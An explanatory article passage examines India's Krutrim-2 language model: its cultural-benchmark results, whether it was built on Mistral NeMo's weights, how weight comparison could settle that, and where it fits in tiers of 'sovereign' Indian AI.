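Aggarwal had argued that foreign models produce a caricature of India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models, including Krutrim-2, with six global ones and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian values or customs overall.

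One of their tests used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the shares of real respondents who chose them, and an exact match would score 1. Krutrim-2 scored 0.46 for the United States and 0.35 for India, the lowest India score of the six Indic models. The other five scored between 0.44 and 0.61 for India. American opinion scored 0.48 when compared with Indian opinion.

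On this measure, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer scores low for every country, while a weak model that spreads its probability evenly can score fairly high for several. Airavata, which did little better than chance on questions about social norms, scored 0.58 for India and 0.59 for the United States. Krutrim-2's low similarity to India is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its statistically significant lean towards American answers is more informative.

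Krutrim-2 did better on customs. It answered 73% of 46 questions about Indian culture correctly, the same as Llama 3.1 8B and second among the Indic models to Sarvam-M, which got 79%. GPT-4o got 85%. Agarwal and colleagues also described social situations, such as a guest eating with the left hand, and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable in India. Krutrim-2 was right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. No other Indic model got above 38%, and GPT-4o got 53%. There were just 29 Indian situations, so small differences mean little, but Krutrim-2's lead over the other Indic models is large.

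Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indian participants to write short essays, most of them with AI suggestions. Sarvam-M's suggestions leaned towards Western foods and celebrities, much as GPT-4o's did. The experiment didn't include Krutrim-2, so it provides no direct evidence about Krutrim's model.

*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) tested a narrower kind of cultural judgement. It asked eight models and 175 disabled people in India and the United States to rate social media comments from 0 to 10 for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Krutrim-2 gave the ableist comments in English an average of 6.37, slightly below the Indian participants' 6.97. Only two of the eight models came closer to the Indian average, and GPT-4o exceeded it by two points.

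Krutrim-2's explanations were worse than its ratings. Given a comment that accused a disabled person of seeking attention, the model said the comment implied that disabled people cannot feel genuine emotions, but it missed the accusation of faking. Its ableism ratings fell when Phutane and Vashistha translated the comments into Hindi, while the Indian participants' ratings stayed about the same. GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings fell even more, but Krutrim had built its model specifically to handle Indian languages.

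A more favourable result comes from *LittiChoQA* (Khandelwal, Mishra and Shah, 2026), a new test of questions about long literary texts in Indic languages. Krutrim-2 reportedly came first of the six models tested. That would fit its strength in writing and translating Indian languages, which is a different skill from judging what Indians consider offensive or polite.

### Where Krutrim-2 stands in 2026

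Other Indian models have since overtaken Krutrim-2 on the general tests Krutrim reported for it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists the best published Indian scores as of August 2026. Sarvam AI's largest model, Sarvam-105B, scores 90.6% on MMLU, compared with 63% for Krutrim-2. The smaller Sarvam-30B scores 92.1% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for Krutrim-2 with ten attempts.

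Size doesn't explain the gap. Sarvam-105B has 106 billion parameters but uses only 10.3 billion of them for each token, fewer than Krutrim-2's 12 billion. It needs more memory than Krutrim-2 but about the same amount of calculation per token. Sarvam did benefit from another year of progress in training methods.

Even Sarvam's scores don't put it among the leading models, whose developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU because the models do too well on it. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, Sarvam-105B scores 78.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scores 94.1%. Krutrim has published no GPQA Diamond score for Krutrim-2.

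The ranking is much less clear in Indian languages. Agarwal and Jain found that Indian developers mostly report different Indic tests, usually with scores that no outsider has checked. They list only BharatBench for Krutrim-2 and miss the ten other Indic tests in Krutrim's table, but those ten don't match the tests they list for Sarvam's models either. Krutrim-2's weights are public, so anyone could run it and Sarvam-30B on the same exam questions from MILU.

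## Does building on Mistral NeMo undercut the claim of a home-grown model?

Mistral NeMo is a 12-billion-parameter language model that the French company Mistral AI developed with the American chipmaker NVIDIA. In its announcement, *Mistral NeMo* (18 July 2024), Mistral AI said it had released a base model and an instruction-tuned version "to promote adoption for researchers and enterprises". The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone adapt the model and sell the result. Hindi was the only Indian language among the eleven in which Mistral said NeMo was particularly strong.

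The first public link between Mistral NeMo and Krutrim came from NVIDIA, around its Mumbai summit that October. In *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Dhupar wrote that Krutrim "is developing a multilingual Indic foundation model using Mistral NeMo 12B". NVIDIA also makes a software package called NeMo, but Dhupar clearly meant the model, which he called "a state-of-the-art LLM".

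Krutrim disclosed that Krutrim-2 was based on Mistral NeMo when it released the model in February 2025. It wrote "built on the Mistral-NeMo architecture" near the top of its product page, and nearly the same words on the download page. *Krutrim-2 Instruct* (2025), the model's entry on the Indian government's AIKosh portal, also includes the phrase. A reader who went straight to Krutrim's benchmark tables could miss the connection, because the company shortens NeMo's name there to "MN-12B".

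Krutrim did not make clear whether it used only Mistral NeMo's architecture or also its weights. If it copied only the architecture, it started from random weights and did all the training itself, so the result would be an Indian model with a French design. If it started from Mistral's weights, the model could already write English, computer code and some Hindi before Krutrim trained it, and would be a French model with further Indian training.

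### Did Krutrim copy the design or the weights?

Krutrim's account of how it trained Krutrim-2 could describe either training from scratch or continued pre-training of someone else's model. Krutrim says it pre-trained the model in several stages, each with a different mix of English, Indic text, code, maths, books and synthetic data. The Indic part alone came to "hundreds of billions of tokens". But Krutrim does not use the words "from scratch" for Krutrim-2. It used them on the download page for Krutrim-1, and in the same place on Krutrim-2's page it wrote "Trained with MN12B architecture". A company that wanted credit for an Indian model had every reason to repeat "from scratch" if it was true.

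The weights can't have come from Krutrim-1, whose layers have different sizes. The figures for NeMo here are from NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Base*, its page for the base model:

| | Krutrim-1 | Krutrim-2 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Width of each layer | 4,608 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 70,400 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Latest training data | April 2023 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
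| Training dates | Oct–Nov 2023 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | May–June 2024 |

Krutrim-2's vocabulary is exactly the same size as NeMo's. This is a better clue that Krutrim-2 started from NeMo's weights than the models' matching layers, which copying the architecture alone would also produce. A model stores a row of weights for every token, so inherited weights only work properly with the original developer's tokenizer. A team starting from random weights can choose any tokenizer, and Krutrim had already built one for Indian languages.

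That alone could be a coincidence, because 131,072 is a power of two and so a natural choice, but the tokenizer files make coincidence unlikely. Krutrim uploaded a main tokenizer file of 17.1 megabytes, a list of special tokens of 552 bytes and a settings file of 178 kilobytes. In *Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407*, a copy of NeMo re-saved by the software company Unsloth AI, the same three files are 17.1 megabytes, 552 bytes and 177 kilobytes. The main file is only 9.26 megabytes in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407*, probably because newer software saves the same tokenizer in a longer form. A new tokenizer for Indian scripts would almost certainly have had a different file size. Krutrim could have kept NeMo's tokenizer and still trained the model from scratch, but that would be an odd choice for a company that had built its own tokenizer.

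The other evidence is weaker:

- Both models have training data up to April 2024. Krutrim started training that December and could easily have collected newer text. But its download page follows the layout of NVIDIA's so closely that someone may have copied the date along with the headings. The page has at least one wrong date already, since it puts Krutrim-2's release in January 2024, before the training.
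- Dhupar wrote that Krutrim was "using" NeMo, and in the same post that Sarvam AI had trained its Sarvam 1 model "from scratch". He evidently knew the difference. He was also writing marketing copy, some weeks before the training run that Krutrim describes.
- Krutrim-2 matches the NeMo base model almost exactly on two common-sense tests and falls behind it on factual ones. Further training on new text tends to have this effect, because it overwrites some of what the model had learned. Two separately trained models of the same size could also end up this close.

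Outside researchers have treated Krutrim-2 as an adapted model. *Improving Multilingual Capabilities with Cultural and Local Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues, 2025) lists its method as "vocabulary expansion", or adding tokens to an existing model and training it further. The paper gives no evidence for this, and the label looks wrong because the vocabulary did not grow. Even without that label, the tokenizer and Krutrim's wording make it likely that the company started from Mistral's weights.

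### Could Krutrim have trained it from scratch in two months?

The training dates are not good evidence against training from scratch. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 12-billion-parameter model takes 7.2 × 10²² operations for every trillion tokens. If Krutrim spent 45 of its roughly 60 days on pre-training and the rest on fine-tuning, and each H100 again sustained 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would complete about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in those 45 days.

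| Pre-training tokens | Operations | H100s needed for 45 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²² | 23 | 25,000 |
| 2 trillion (as for Krutrim-1) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 93 | 100,000 |
| 5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 231 | 250,000 |
| 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 463 | 500,000 |

A few hundred chips would have been enough for a thorough job. Mistral and NVIDIA had far more, training NeMo on 3,072 H100s, according to Briski in *Mistral AI and NVIDIA Unveil Mistral NeMo 12B*. At the same rate, that many chips could process 10 trillion tokens in about a week. Krutrim hasn't published how many chips or tokens it used in total, so outsiders can't tell which row applies.

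Two months would also have been plenty of time to adapt NeMo. Between 24 July and 10 August 2024, NVIDIA cut NeMo down to 8 billion parameters and trained the smaller version on another 380 billion tokens.

Krutrim-2's quality is harder to reconcile with training from scratch than its development time is. It scored 16 points higher than Krutrim-1 on the MMLU exam questions. A larger model helps, but a gain this large from random weights would probably also have required much more or much better data, and Krutrim describes no such change. Starting from NeMo, which scores higher than both Krutrim models, would easily explain the result.

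### How the published weights could settle it

Anyone can download both models and compare their weights. Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated values in matching positions, even if they share an architecture and much of their training data, because the order of the units within a layer depends on the random start. A model that starts from another's weights stays close to them, since fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, and even long further training rarely removes the resemblance.

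The usual way to compare two models' weights is cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* list the numbers in the same block of weights from each model, their similarity is Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One of NeMo's larger blocks has 5,120 × 14,336 weights, or about 73 million, going by the sizes in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407*. Unrelated lists of that length would typically have a similarity of about 1/√73,000,000, or 0.0001, by chance. Even 0.01 would therefore be a strong sign of common origin, and a model adapted from NeMo should score far higher.

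The test needs a few gigabytes from each model and an ordinary computer. It would work even though Krutrim released only the fine-tuned version of Krutrim-2 and stored each weight in four bytes where Mistral used two. Nobody appears to have published the result, but Krutrim could also answer the question with a short statement.

### The case against Krutrim, and the replies

Few named critics have faulted Krutrim for building on NeMo. The earlier accusation was that its chatbot was a wrapper around OpenAI's technology, and the best-known criticism of 2025 was about the company's cloud service.

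Sarvam AI, a rival of Krutrim, caused a much bigger argument in May 2025 when it released Sarvam-M, a model adapted from Mistral Small. The government had chosen Sarvam a month earlier to build India's first sovereign model. *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025) quotes Puneet Pandey, whose firm runs the astrology service AstroSage AI, as saying, "Fine-tuning is now a commodity." Part of his complaint was that Sarvam, with its government connections and access to chips, should have aimed higher. Krutrim had no such mandate, but its founder had insisted in 2023 that his first model was more than light fine-tuning, so Pandey's point about fine-tuning would also apply to Krutrim-2 if it began as Mistral's model.

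The most damaging argument comes from Aggarwal's own complaint that foreign models learn about India from foreign sources. If Krutrim inherited NeMo's weights, it inherited whatever Mistral had taught the model about India, and it couldn't check what that was. The *Mistral NeMo* entry in the OSAI Index, a European index of how open AI models are, records almost no information about the base model's training data. Training on hundreds of billions of Indic tokens would dilute Mistral's influence without removing it. That influence may partly explain why Krutrim-2 leaned towards American answers on survey questions, though models trained from scratch in India also learn from a lot of American text.

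Krutrim's defenders can reply that open models are meant to be adapted. Mistral published NeMo for this purpose, and NVIDIA encourages users to customise it. The licence is irrevocable, so neither Mistral nor a foreign government can switch off a copy on an Indian server. That gives an Indian company much more independence than paying for access to GPT-4o would. But a company that could only adapt Mistral's models would have no newer ones to build on if Mistral stopped publishing weights. Krutrim had already trained one model itself before adapting NeMo, so it had at least some of the skills to continue alone.

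Cost is the other common defence. Indian AI startups raised $780.5 million in 2024, compared with $97 billion for American ones, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. In Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*, the investor Pratyush Chaudhury makes a similar defence of Sarvam-M, citing India's limited access to advanced chips and the scarcity of text in Indian languages.

This helps explain why India has no rival to the largest American models, but it explains less about a 12-billion-parameter one. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, pre-training a model of that size would cost about $250,000 on two trillion tokens and about $1.25 million on ten trillion. Krutrim announced $230 million of investment in the week it released the model. The main saving from starting with NeMo would have come before the final run, in collecting and cleaning data, testing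 data mixtures, and paying for failed runs. Krutrim-1's modest results suggest that the company needed help with this earlier work.

The starting model also limits how good an adapted model can be. Kadiyala and colleagues fine-tuned two other foreign models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, on 485,000 examples in Hindi and English. On five Hindi tests, the fine-tuned models averaged 75% and 78%, against 63% for Krutrim-2. Even before fine-tuning, they had averaged 71% and 76%. The researchers were promoting their own models, and multiple-choice tests in one language don't measure Krutrim-2's main strength, translation into many languages. Still, an Indian developer who wanted good Hindi and was willing to start from a foreign model had better options than Krutrim-2.

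### Does hosting a foreign model count?

In April 2025 Aggarwal announced that Krutrim was "one of the world's first" companies to host Llama 4, Meta's new family of open models, on Indian servers. Krutrim's cloud already offered models from DeepSeek. It charged 7 to 17 rupees per million tokens, which Aggarwal presented as "democratising access" for Indian developers.

Business Today's *'Entire offering is just a repackaging'* (2025) reported the response of Aaditya Aanand, who was building a product called multibagg.ai: "You are not building India's future, you are just renting it locally." Aanand also said that an intern with a good PC could do the same work in a bedroom, and that small models from Google and OpenAI cost less than 10 rupees.

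Aanand was right that hosting an open model takes no research. His bedroom comparison was an exaggeration, since the larger of the two Llama 4 models has about 400 billion parameters and needs some 800 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Serving it reliably to thousands of customers also takes engineering, though of a kind that is ordinary for cloud companies. His price comparison is hard to judge because he didn't say whether he meant the tokens users send or the ones they get back, which usually cost more.

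Aggarwal had not claimed to have made Llama 4. He argued that independence "requires not just building our own models, but also creating the infrastructure ecosystem". For a bank or ministry that must keep its records in India, a foreign model hosted in India may well be more useful than an Indian model hosted abroad. Dhupar's definition of sovereign AI also stresses domestic infrastructure and local data and doesn't mention where the weights came from, although NVIDIA sells the chips for that infrastructure and benefits from a broad definition. Hosting protects data and access, but it provides no evidence that Krutrim can build a model, which was the claim that made the company famous.

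### Which tier does Krutrim-2 belong in?

Agarwal and Jain tried to replace the argument over the word "sovereign" with three tiers:

1. Fully indigenous: an Indian organisation trains the model from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data.
2. India-led, with global components: an Indian organisation develops the model but may use foreign cloud computers, foreign training software or a mixture of Indian and global data.
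3. India-adapted: an Indian organisation fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a foreign base model, "without ground-up development in India".

They put Krutrim-2 in the second tier without explaining why. That placement is fair if Krutrim copied only NeMo's design. Krutrim-2 might even qualify for the first tier, since the definition doesn't rule out a foreign architecture, but Krutrim would have to show where it trained the model and how much of the data was Indian.

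If Krutrim inherited the weights, the second tier is hard to defend. The third covers foreign base models that a developer has "otherwise adapted", which includes further pre-training, however long. Agarwal and Jain apply the rule this way to Varya, a video generator from the Indian company Avataar AI, which they put in the third tier because Avataar derived it from an Alibaba model. On the present evidence, Krutrim-2 probably belongs there too. But the tier also includes models that were fine-tuned only briefly, while Krutrim-2 had hundreds of billions of tokens of new Indic training. A fourth tier for long further pre-training would describe it better than any of the three.

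Sarvam's 2026 models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, are in the first tier. According to Agarwal and Jain, Sarvam trained both from scratch on data it compiled itself, using a cluster of H100s in India provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. An important difference between the two companies is that Krutrim was not among the 12 organisations the programme supported. Private money was not the obstacle for Krutrim, which had announced far more than the $53 million Sarvam had raised by May 2025.

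Sarvam got there partly by adapting foreign models. It adapted one for OpenHathi in 2023, trained the small Sarvam 1 from scratch in 2024, and returned to adapting with Sarvam-M in 2025. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* presents that work as a way to learn about the later stages of training, on the way to "a Sovereign AI Ecosystem in India". The company now also runs open-weight models on servers in India, which Aanand mocked Krutrim for doing. It launched the service in July, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* It is also building a model with more than a trillion parameters on about 2,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA has invested $75 million in the company.
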